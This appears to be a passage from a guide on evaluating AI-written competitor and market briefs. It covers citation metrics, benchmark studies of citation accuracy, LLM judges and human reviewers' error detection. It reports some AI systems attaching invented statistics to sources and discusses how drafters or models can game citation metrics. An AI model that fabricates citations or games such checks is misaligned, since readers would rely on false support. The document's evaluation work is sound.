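Even if the team fixed every fault in the table and coverage, recall and precision all reached 100%, the scores would not reflect the missing condition, because all three are calculated from claims that are in the brief.

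Measuring omissions requires a list, made separately, of what the brief ought to contain. Researchers call the items on such a list "nuggets". In Mayfield and colleagues' framework, a nugget is a question with one or more acceptable answers, each tied to the documents that support it. A person called the assessor writes the questions, and the system never sees them. The score is simple:

Content completeness = required facts the brief gives correctly ÷ required facts on the list

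Mayfield and colleagues give an example in which a Hollywood reporter asks when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* were each the highest-grossing film, and what the studios did to bring audiences back. The assessor lists five nuggets. The AI system writes 16 sentences, but 11 don't count toward precision because some need no citation, some repeat earlier points, and two are well sourced but answer none of the questions. The remaining five all have accurate citations, so precision is 100%. But three of those five cover the same nugget, the re-release of *Avatar* in China, so the report covers only three of the five nuggets, or 60%. It omits when *Avatar* first took the record and when it regained it, although the reporter explicitly asked for those dates.

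For the Northfield pricing decision, a list might have five questions:

1. How large is the price cut?
2. Which products does it cover?
3. Which customers can get it?
4. When does it start and end?
5. How does the new price compare with ours?

If the brief answers all but the third question, its content completeness is 80%. This unweighted score is too high, because the missing answer would change the decision. Giving the third question three times the weight of the others lowers the score to 4/7, or 57%. For a strategic decision, it is even better to mark some facts as essential and send the brief back if any are missing.

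The difficulty is that somebody has to think of the right questions. Mayfield and colleagues acknowledge that nuggets are opinions, and cite earlier work in which people's summaries of the same material varied markedly. One remedy is the pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed in 2004. Several people summarize the material separately, and a fact gets more weight the more summaries contain it. Three colleagues from sales, finance and strategy could do something similar in 15 minutes by each listing what they would need to know. Han and colleagues had one expert write the required content for each of their 50 test reports and a second expert from the same field review it.

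The questions are also easier to foresee than the answers. A reviewer can ask who can get a price without knowing that Northfield excluded existing customers. A company can therefore keep a standing list of questions for each common type of claim. For a price, the list would ask who gets it, where, for how long and on what contract. For a market share, it would ask which market is covered, whether the share is by revenue or by units, in what period and according to whom. Asking these questions would reveal many missing conditions. It would not have revealed the local threats that the West Midlands Police played down, unless someone had thought to ask about danger to the visiting fans as well as from them.

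Whoever writes the list should do it before reading the draft, because a fluent brief can easily persuade a reader that the topics it covers are the ones that matter. Similarly, Mayfield and colleagues want people to create the test material, so that systems are not rewarded for resembling another machine's output. Patel and colleagues do use a model to produce their nuggets, but it extracts them from text written by human experts, and most of the human annotators found no irrelevant nuggets among those they checked.

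### Pass marks and how people can game them

Benchmarks exist mainly to compare systems, so they don't set a passing score. If a company set its own at 90%, a 20-claim brief could pass with two unsupported claims, and the decision could depend on those two.

Human writing isn't always fully supported either. In a small sample of published academic text that Patel and colleagues checked by hand, sources fully supported about 85% of sentences. But a company has only one brief to correct, and the review has already identified which sentences fail, so the brief can meet a higher standard. If it is for strategic or external use, every claim that needs a source should have full support by sign-off or be clearly marked as unverified. In a published document, unverified factual claims should usually be removed.

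Percentages are more useful before and after the review than during it. Coverage is easy to count, so a company can return any draft below 100% before a reviewer reads it. Afterward, the company can average recall and content completeness over many first drafts to see whether a tool is improving and which kinds of brief need the most care.

People and models will adapt their writing to any metric that affects whether their work is approved. The easiest way to game a citation metric is to cite more. Liu, Zhang and Liang point out that a response citing every page on the internet for each statement would have high recall, but its low precision would reveal the problem. *ALiiCE* (2024), a method for scoring citations within sentences, gives no credit to a citation that cannot support the claim by itself if the other citations can support it without that one.

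Padding is harder to detect. Adding 20 trivial claims with perfect citations, such as the address of Northfield's head office, would raise the Northfield brief's recall from 60% to 80% (32/40) without correcting any errors. To address this, Mayfield and colleagues leave accurate but irrelevant sentences out of the score and limit the report's length.

Deleting claims also raises the scores. Removing the four uncited claims raises coverage to 100% and recall to 75%, and removing all eight unsupported claims raises both to 100%. Deletion is often right, but some of the deleted claims may be true and important. Writers can also make a claim too vague to fail a check, so that a 15% price cut becomes "recent activity on pricing", or relabel a factual claim as analysis so that it no longer needs a source. The list of required facts is the best defence against all of these, because a vague or missing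 answer gets no credit.

Some published scoring rules would encourage padding if a company copied them for short briefs. Han and colleagues give marks for the number of supporting citations, and full marks require at least 91. That may suit a long expert report, but it is absurd for a one-page brief on Northfield. In Zhu and colleagues' training method, up to 12% of the citation reward depends on how evenly citations are spread through the text and how many different sources the report cites, counting no more than six. Neither paper reports that models exploited these rules. Still, an even spread of citations has little to do with whether they are right, and it makes a text look well researched to anyone who doesn't open them.

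Drafters can also game the list of required facts. If a person or model has the questions while drafting, the brief will answer them and perhaps nothing else. Withholding them from the tool would still be a mistake, because asking who can get Northfield's new price is the simplest way to make sure the brief includes this. A company can put the standing questions in the request and hold back a few others, written for the particular decision, to test the result.

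## How accurate AI citations are and what automatic checks miss

Tests published in 2025 and 2026 found that AI research tools usually cite real pages on the right subject, but that many of those pages don't support the sentence they're cited for. For leading commercial models, about a fifth to well over half of citations were unsupported. Most of these tests used a language model to check the citations, so the accuracy of that checking affects both the published results and any company that screens its own briefs the same way.

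### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified*, which a team at the consulting firm PwC published in May 2026, tested 14 models. Each wrote cited reports using a research agent with web search, on questions from two existing collections. Software then paired each sentence with the page it cited and ran three tests:

- **Link:** the page opens. This needs no language model.
- **Relevance:** an LLM judge, meaning a language model that checks another model's text, reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it covers the same topic as the sentence.
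- **Fact check:** an LLM judge compares the facts, figures and dates in the sentence with the page. The citation fails if the page contradicts them or doesn't mention them, or if the judge is uncertain.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
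| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 84% | 69% | 24% |

The three open models, which anyone can download, produced a cited report for only 17–40% of questions, compared with 83–100% for the commercial models.

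Clicking a link and finding a page about the right company gives a reviewer little evidence that the cited sentence is correct. Upgrading to a newer model does not guarantee better accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5 on the fact check, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, although Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The PwC team checked only 50–100 of the fact-check judge's decisions by hand. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some citations may have failed on sentences they were never meant to cover. The relevance test could fail a long filing if the relevant paragraph came after the cut-off. Each model may also have answered only 30 of the 130 questions in the collections, since every success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth.

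PwC advises companies on AI, so it might benefit from a finding that AI reports need checking, but it has no obvious reason to favour one model over another. The team ran the models in its own research agent, so the scores don't measure the finished products that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell.

### Searching more and citing worse

The PwC team also tested two of the models with seven different limits on tool calls, from 2 to 150. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as a web search. The table gives the share of citations that passed the fact check.

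| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 62% | 59% | 58% |

The paper summarises this as an average drop of about 42%, but the fall was 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. Over half of GPT-5.4's fall came between two and ten calls. The rates of working links and relevant pages stayed at 92% or more at every level.

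The team's explanation is information overload, meaning that a model credits more facts to the wrong page when it has more pages to combine. This fits what Hirsch and colleagues found about components that combine documents. But a model that can search only twice probably also writes a simpler report that stays close to one or two pages, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, a company might get better citations from several narrow briefs on Northfield than from one broad report, though none of these studies tested this.

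Results from finished products make it doubtful that searching more is harmful in itself. For *ReportBench* (2025), Li, Zeng and colleagues at ByteDance collected reports from OpenAI's and Google's deep research products in July 2025 by requesting 100 literature surveys. They used GPT-4o to find the passage on each cited page closest to the statement and compare the two. The sources supported 79% of the cited statements in OpenAI's reports and 73% in Google's. An average report had 88 cited statements from OpenAI's product and 96 from Google's, so about 19 and 26 of them, respectively, were unsupported.

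OpenAI's product ran on a model called o3. When Li and colleagues gave plain o3 a search tool and limited it to five tool calls, its sources supported only 31% of its cited statements. The product presumably searched far more than five times and still did much better, so the software built around a model seems to matter a lot.

ReportBench also checked statements with no citation by having two Gemini models search the web and vote on each one. The models judged 96% of OpenAI's statements and 92% of Google's to be correct, so an uncited claim is often true. If the claim matters enough to justify the search, a reviewer should look for a source before deleting it.

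### Where the errors enter

In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues reported citation recall for three open-source systems that had led a public ranking in May. On 20 questions, recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

They also traced each error in the final reports to the component that introduced it. In AI-Q, 85% came from the orchestrator, the component that assembles the report. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors. In these, the sentence matched material the orchestrator had received, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the material had no source. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were unsupported content. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to sources that didn't contain them. Yet TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well for general quality as MS-Agent's, so a reader could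 not have told from the writing which system to distrust.

A reviewer can often repair an AI-Q-style error by finding the right reference. An invented statistic has to go.

In a test on 50 questions, two simple changes seemed to improve AI-Q's recall, which was originally 64.5%. Adding the instruction "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" raised it to 69.6%. Giving the orchestrator excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes raised it to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so chance could account for some of the gain, but the instruction is easy to add to a prompt.

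An LLM judge produced these figures too. The judge and human labellers each gave 50 sentences one of six labels, and they agreed on 76% of the sentences.

AI companies have released newer models since these citation tests. Claude Haiku 5.5's error-free result in Lijo's experiment is encouraging, but the task was much narrower. The percentages above are best read as results for particular models on particular dates, so a company choosing a tool now needs to score some of its own briefs.

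### Checks by people

The broadest assessment by human judges is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions, which they had collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

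The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included claims that the cited source did not support and answers with no source. Accuracy problems affected 20%, and missing context affected 14%. Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15–24% for the other three assistants.

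The share of answers with significant problems varied widely by type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, it was 48% for a question about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 9% for one about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A question about a competitor's current prices is more like the trade war question, because the answer changes quickly and depends on details.

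The journalists were judging how AI products handled their own employers' work, and each question included an instruction to use that broadcaster's sources where possible. Both may have affected the ratings. The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. The organisers wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, according to the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a trade report from July 2026, still quoted the 2025 figures.

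A rating for a whole answer doesn't show how many of its sentences are wrong. *A Sentence-Level Assessment Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated Study Summaries*, presented by Viji Queen, Alisha and colleagues at a conference in November 2026, scored 180 sentences that an AI tool had written about 38 clinical studies. The average score was 6.12 out of 7, but 7.2% of the sentences had a critical inaccuracy and 8.9% had a critical omission. At these rates, a 20-sentence brief would average about 1.4 critical inaccuracies and 1.8 critical omissions.

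The errors mostly involved subgroup results, finer points about safety and the interpretation of outcomes. Northfield's price cut, which applied only to new customers, is similar to a subgroup result, so summaries of business news may well contain the same kinds of errors. The team works for MadeAi, which makes the tool, and compared the tool's summaries with ones written by experts. A vendor has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults, so the true error rates could be higher.

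### How an LLM judge checks a claim

An LLM judge receives a claim, the text of the cited page and instructions on what counts as support. It looks for the relevant passage, compares it with the claim and returns a verdict, usually with a reason. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms cites an online calculus textbook. The citation passes for relevance because the textbook covers Taylor series, but it fails for factual support because the textbook defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum.

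The judge can pass a bad citation (a false acceptance) or fail a good one (a false rejection). False acceptances are worse for a company because the error stays in the brief and looks verified.

In a July 2026 follow-up study, PwC planted errors in about 60% of the claims in a long AI-written report and obtained reference labels from six language models and a human reviewer. It then tested eight judges on 624 claim-citation pairs, of which only 18.4% had full factual support. It scored the judges by F1, which balances the share of passed citations that are good against the share of good citations that pass. A perfect judge scores 1. The eight scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on factual support. The differences were within the margin of error, so the more expensive judges had no clear advantage. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest but cost about 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest judge.

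Judges with similar F1 scores differed substantially in the kinds of mistake they made. The two judges in this table are invented, but the numbers of good and bad citations match those in the test.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good citations passed, out of 115 | 86 | 102 |
| Bad citations passed, out of 509 | 29 | 55 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The two judges have the same score, but the lenient one lets through nearly twice as many bad citations. The strict one creates more work because it would flag about seven of the 16 cited claims in the Northfield brief, and three of those would be fine.

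Mistakes like these also affect how to read the earlier percentages. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% on a fact check, which would imply that about 70% of its citations were supported if the strict judge did the marking, or about 56% if the lenient judge did. The error rates may not carry over from one test to the other, but a judge's mistakes could clearly move a score by more than the gap between many of the models.

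Automatic labels are least reliable on difficult cases. Where the six labelling models disagreed about factual support, each matched the human reviewer's decision only 43–67% of the time. Two of the six were also among the eight judges under test, which may have slightly inflated those two judges' scores.

### Facts that are missing

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges notice omissions in AI-style notes of medical consultations, a field where audits have found omission to be the most common error. The lead author works at Composo, which runs LLM judges commercially.

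The team started with notes that were complete according to a checked list of facts from the consultation's transcript. They then made copies with one flaw each, removing a fact from 293 copies and adding or altering something in 202. A judge read the transcript and scored both versions without being told which was which. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the flawed version got the lower score, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance.

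Fox and colleagues tried eight designs, varying whether they asked the judge about missing information, whether it gave a yes/no answer or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. Paired discrimination was 0.79–0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50–0.63 for omissions.

The judge did worse without a perfect copy to compare each note with, and in real use no such copy exists. One design flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32% of the complete ones. Among the designs that flagged fewer notes, the best caught 8.3% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the complete notes. Telling the judge to look for missing information mostly made it more likely to flag any note, whether or not something was missing.

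The likely reason is that an invented sentence gives the judge something to look up in the source, and an omission doesn't.

What helped was to turn the search for gaps into a series of specific questions:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second step removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by importance.
3. A model checks whether each fact appears in the note.
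4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The four-step check caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single long prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9%, still missing nearly two thirds, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. The single prompt cost about five cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the four-step check. However, it returned only a score, while the four-step check identified the missing fact.

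The separate verdicts mattered more than the list. A judge that received the list but still gave one overall score improved only from 0.57 to 0.63 in paired discrimination, while a version that gave a verdict on each fact reached 0.79. Averaging the verdicts lost most of this gain, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. A rule that sends back any brief lacking an essential fact avoids this problem. A judge might well approve the Northfield brief if asked whether it is complete, but asking whether it states which customers can get the new price gives the judge a specific fact to look for.

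The method missed almost every note in which a fact was absent from its proper place but appeared elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the single prompt flagged four and the four-step version flagged none. A similar error in business would be a sales sheet that announces a price cut in its headline but limits it to new customers in a footnote on the back, where many buyers will never see the restriction.

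The four-step version was also weak on added and altered content, with a paired discrimination of about 0.66. A company that wants to screen for both kinds of error needs two separate checks.

It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to market briefs. The main results come from one family of GPT models. The eight designs ran without extended reasoning, and adding it raised a plain judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. The single prompt that caught 36.9% used extended reasoning. Without it, the same prompt caught only about 10% of omissions and raised false alarms on nearly 10% of complete notes. Gemini judges showed the same gap between the two kinds of error, although one of them caught about a fifth of omissions with few false alarms. The alarm thresholds also failed to transfer to notes from commercial products, where the single prompt flagged 85% of notes with a known omission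 but also 44% of notes in which earlier checks had found nothing wrong. After the team reset the threshold, the prompt caught 32% with 5% false alarms. Anyone using such a check would have to set the threshold on their own documents.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways of finding missing content. Simply asking a model what was missing worked surprisingly well compared with more elaborate approaches, though it was less robust and gave less detail. This result is more favourable to simple methods than the medical study's, but the best detector in that study was also a single prompt. It's still unclear how complex a method the task needs.

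### One hundred planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers on a different task, finding faults in a document without its sources. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini and two commercial review tools between March and June 2026. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, including a deleted statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion.

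The models presumably found some other omissions, since Litvak had deleted text to create many of the errors, but the paper doesn't give a separate detection rate for omissions. Litvak's first set of errors consisted of more basic mistakes, which the models found so easily that the test was useless.

Combining different models helped much more than repeating one. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, while pooling the general-purpose models raised the total to 91. But the 11 systems in the results together made about 3,600 comments, or roughly 360 per paper before removing duplicates, and Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong. A language model also decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. Nobody could expect a manager to read 360 comments on a market report carefully, so the figure of 93 is an upper limit on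 what these tools could find together and is little guide to what a company would gain from them.

### Screening a brief before a person reads it

| Automatic check | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests links and citation coverage | Dead links, claims with no citation | Real pages that don't support the claim |
| An LLM judge compares each claim with the cited passage | Changed figures, invented details | Subtle distortions, outdated or weak sources, anything left out |
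| A model checks the brief against a list of required facts | Some omissions | Facts nobody listed, conditions in the wrong place |

The first check takes so little effort that every cited brief should go through it. The second is worth running when a missed error would do more harm than wasting a few minutes of someone's time. The judge should come from a different model family than the drafter, because models from the same family may miss the same errors. It should also quote the passage behind each verdict so that a person can confirm it quickly.

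The judge's flags help a reviewer decide which claims to check first, but a pass is a weak reason to skip a claim. For private or easily reversed uses, a company might reasonably accept these passes and have someone check a sample. For strategic or published work, the reviewer still needs to open every cited source, since even the strict judge in the example passed about one bad citation in 18.

Screening also changes which errors are left for the reviewer to find. Suppose 10% of drafts have one serious error, half of them commission errors and half omissions. If the judge catches 80% of the commission errors and none of the omissions, 6% of drafts still have an error, and five out of six of those errors are omissions. Under Lijo's formula, the lower error rate would cut the best checking time from about 12 minutes to nine, but the formula assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to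 find as before, and they would probably be harder. A reviewer who spent those nine minutes reopening links would be looking only for the commission errors, a sixth of what remains.

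## How often human reviewers catch errors

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of the errors in a text that they find. Lijo's formula assumes a high rate, with the 12-minute check in the main example finding about 92% of defects. In tests where people reviewed texts with known errors, they usually did much worse, often finding between a quarter and a half of them. Nearly all of these tests come from medicine, where doctors edit and sign AI drafts, so they are only a rough guide to reviewing competitor and market summaries.

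### Consultants with a misleading AI

The closest business evidence is an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues report in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. According to Business Data Solutions' summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

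On 18 subtasks that suited the AI, all about developing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, were 25.1% faster and produced answers of about 40% higher quality.

The researchers chose another task so that the AI would fail. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes it as a difficult brand strategy case in which consultants had to reconcile spreadsheet figures with subtle clues in interview notes. Competitor briefs often pose the same problem, because a remark in one document can change the meaning of a number in another. According to One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, written by one of the researchers, the team struggled to find a task that skilled people could do and the AI couldn't, and settled on one where it would give a "wrong, but convincing" answer.

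Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants answered correctly. In the two groups with GPT-4, 60.0% and 70.6% did, which is 19 percentage points lower on average.

The experiment measured the consultants' final answers, so this figure isn't a detection rate. They were solving a case with an assistant available, not checking a finished summary for errors. About 15% of consultants got the case wrong without any AI. Some of those who answered correctly with GPT-4 may have spotted its mistake, while others may never have asked it the decisive question.

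The study also used an old model. The journal version came out in March 2026, as Digital Fluency notes, but the consultants used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would probably solve the case. The finding about people is more likely to last. The consultants had the evidence in front of them and belonged to a group that could usually interpret it correctly, yet a convincing wrong answer still misled many of them.

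### Planted errors in replies to patients

Researchers can measure review more directly by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers remove. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study of this kind that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. They showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors.

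Most of the 20 physicians who each reviewed four faulty draft replies missed serious mistakes, Medical Economics reported. Fox and colleagues, who collected published figures on human reviewers to compare with their LLM judges, put the detection rate at about a quarter to a third, roughly the same for omissions as for factual errors. At that rate, between 53 and 60 of the 80 reviews would have let a faulty reply go out.

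The study was a simulation, and doctors at work often don't use the AI's draft at all, in which case its errors do no harm. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such tools. In three live pilots, clinicians used between 12% and 20% of the drafts at first. In one of these pilots, they used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

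That is little help to a company that wants to use the market briefs it orders. Ignoring a draft also takes time and does not identify its errors. In another pilot in the review, physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying.

### Better results

*CARE* (2026), a paper about software that flags likely errors in medical summaries, describes a task closer to reviewing a competitor brief. Without the software, three clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions in AI summaries. Fox and colleagues consider this an optimistic upper bound because the clinicians had the source document beside the summary. The paper reports 79.0% for review with the software, but that figure counts every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician didn't mark it. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

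Doctors in a Seoul emergency department did better on a single error. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six physicians write discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then by editing AI drafts. One draft listed a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

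Five out of six is encouraging but imprecise. Even if we treat the six physicians as a random sample, the result is compatible with a true catch rate of about 44% to 97% for this one error. The physicians also had an advantage that few managers have when they approve a competitor brief, because they had written up the same 50 cases themselves in a session that ended an hour earlier.

Song and colleagues also found that editing slightly lowered the AI drafts' ratings for completeness and correctness. Three other physicians rated all the notes on a five-point scale without knowing who or what had written them. The unedited AI drafts scored 4.34 for completeness and 4.45 for correctness, and the edited versions scored 4.23 and 4.38. The edited notes were more concise and still scored higher than the handwritten ones. But reviewers evidently remove some good material along with the bad, and a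 detection rate doesn't measure that loss.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI note-taking, reports the most impressive result. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%. This is not a good guide to how well review of AI summaries will work, because a word that speech-recognition software transcribes wrongly often makes the sentence look odd, while a language model's errors usually come in sentences that read well.

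Fox and colleagues mention two more comparisons. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports caught 61.8% on average, but unlike a missing fact, a missing word can leave a visible gap in its sentence. Two physicians who had to decide whether a clinical text contained an error were right 81% and 69% of the time. These percentages measure overall accuracy rather than error detection, because they include correct texts that the physicians left alone.

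| Reviewers and text | What they caught | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 physicians, AI-drafted replies to patients | About a quarter to a third of errors | Four faulty drafts among 18 |
| Three clinicians, AI medical summaries | 50.4% of omissions | Source document alongside |
| 12 radiologists, reports with missing words | 42–92% of omissions, depending on the reader | The report itself contains clues to the gap |
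| Six emergency physicians, AI discharge notes | Five of the six removed the one invented procedure | They had already written up the same cases |
| Human review of speech-recognition notes | Significant errors fell by about 88% | Errors were very common |

### What separates good reviewers from poor ones

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate a cause. They still give some hints.

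Detection rates vary widely between reviewers. On the same task, the best of the 12 radiologists caught more than twice as many omissions as the worst. A company's average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to what the person signing a brief will find. Experience may explain some of the variation, as the emergency department study suggests, although that evidence comes from one physician and one error. Familiarity with the case probably matters too. A doctor who remembers the patient will notice a splint that was never there, just as a salesperson who lost a deal to Northfield last week will notice a wrong price.

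Review time has a less obvious effect. The emergency physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each AI-assisted note, and most still removed the invented procedure, but the notes were short and familiar. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. A brief with 20 claims and 20 sources needs more time.

Fox and colleagues describe a small example of how haste can affect review. A physician on their team graded the importance of 24 facts from consultations in under eight minutes, and disagreed with the AI's grade on 15 of them. On a second look, the physician raised five to critical because the context made them more serious than they had seemed. One was a cough in a patient whose leg symptoms suggested a blood clot. The physician could see the AI's grades and reasoning the second time, which may also have influenced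 the changes, so they can't be attributed to the extra time alone.

The frequency of errors may matter too. Reviewers did best on the speech-recognition notes, where errors were common. This would fit what Caruso and colleagues found about rare targets in visual search. The emergency department result is an exception, since the drafts contained only one invention in 50 cases.

Easy access to the source should help most with errors that a reader can't recognise from general knowledge, such as a profit margin of 17% when the filing lists 14%. The clinicians in the *CARE* study had the source and found about half the omissions, compared with a quarter to a third in the study by Biro and colleagues. But the BCG consultants also had their spreadsheet and interview notes, so having the source evidently isn't enough. A reviewer has to consult it before forming a view from the summary.

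### One verdict for a whole summary

A reviewer who signs off on a summary gives a single verdict on many claims. In principle, one false claim should be enough to withhold sign-off. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people who judge summaries apply that rule.

The researchers used four existing collections of summaries, each summary labeled as faithful to its source or not. Five language models then judged every sentence separately, giving it 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. The researchers used these judgments to calculate two scores for each summary. The minimum, which is the strict rule, is 0 if any sentence fails. The mean is the share of sentences that pass. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67.

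If people applied the strict rule, their labels should follow the minimum more closely than the mean. In two of the collections, the labels correlated better with the mean for all five judging models. In the other two, they did so for three of the five. With the largest model, for example, the labels in one collection had a correlation of 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum.

The models' mistakes alone could produce this pattern, because one false alarm reduces the minimum to 0 but barely moves the mean. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues had a person label 492 sentences. They then showed mathematically that the models' error rates, at most 29%, were low enough for the comparison to hold.

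They also looked for errors in summaries that had been labelled faithful. Depending on the collection, between 2% and 40% of these summaries contained a sentence that all five models rejected. A person checked 78 such sentences against the sources and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. Some of these were harmless, such as menu text from a web page. Others contained invented details, swapped names or overstatements, which also appear in business summaries.

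The study doesn't show why the labelers were lenient. Some may have skipped sentences, and others may have noticed a false one but judged the summary good enough. The hand checks also covered only a small sample, and people who label data for research have less at stake than someone whose name goes on a board paper.

It is unclear whether the bias is worse in longer texts. It could be, because a brief with 20 claims, one of them false, has a mean of 0.95 and so leaves an almost perfect impression. But the collection with the longest summaries, which averaged eight or nine sentences, was one of the two with weaker signs of averaging. This doesn't rule out a stronger bias in longer texts, because in a simulation for that collection, the difference between the two correlations was zero even when 40% of the labels followed the averaging rule.

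Someone relying on a sign-off may not know whether "approved" means that every claim is right or that the brief is right on the whole.

### How much people say they check

Reviewers in the experiments were given a text and asked to deal with it, whereas many texts at work are never properly checked.

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 healthcare staff at a Romanian hospital early in 2026. The 56 who used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week reported checking an average of 70.3% of its outputs line by line before putting them in a patient's record. Nearly two thirds of these 56 had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

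Users who trusted the AI more tended to check its output less (a moderate correlation of −0.31). A survey can't establish which came first, but this pattern is what Lijo's formula would predict for people who believe that errors are rare. About three quarters of both users and other staff were concerned about factual errors.

People may also overstate their diligence in a survey, so 70% is more likely to be too high than too low. Even if reviewers do check 70% of documents, finding half the errors in those, as the clinicians in the *CARE* study did with omissions, would mean catching about 35% of all errors.

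Researchers report similar habits. In the *GHOSTCITE* survey (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which had 94 valid responses, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in ready-made references without checking them. Of those who review papers, 76.7% said they don't thoroughly check references, and 74.5% of all respondents thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors.

Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from leading conferences on AI and computer security. They found 739 invalid citations in 604 papers, or about 1% of the papers. The share of papers affected averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Reviewers missed all of these errors, but nobody knows how many others they caught, so the figures don't give a detection rate.

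The reviewers' behaviour is understandable, because a paper may have 30 to 50 references and checking them is slow. Even after software had narrowed the 2.2 million citations to 2,530 doubtful ones, a team of 16 people took about a month to check those by hand.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that anybody checks AI output. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, Williams (2026) describes the US case *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed documents with invented material even though the lawyer's firm required independent verification of AI output. Williams criticizes the firm's policy for not indicating how much verification the particular tool and task needed.

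### Omissions and the limits of reading

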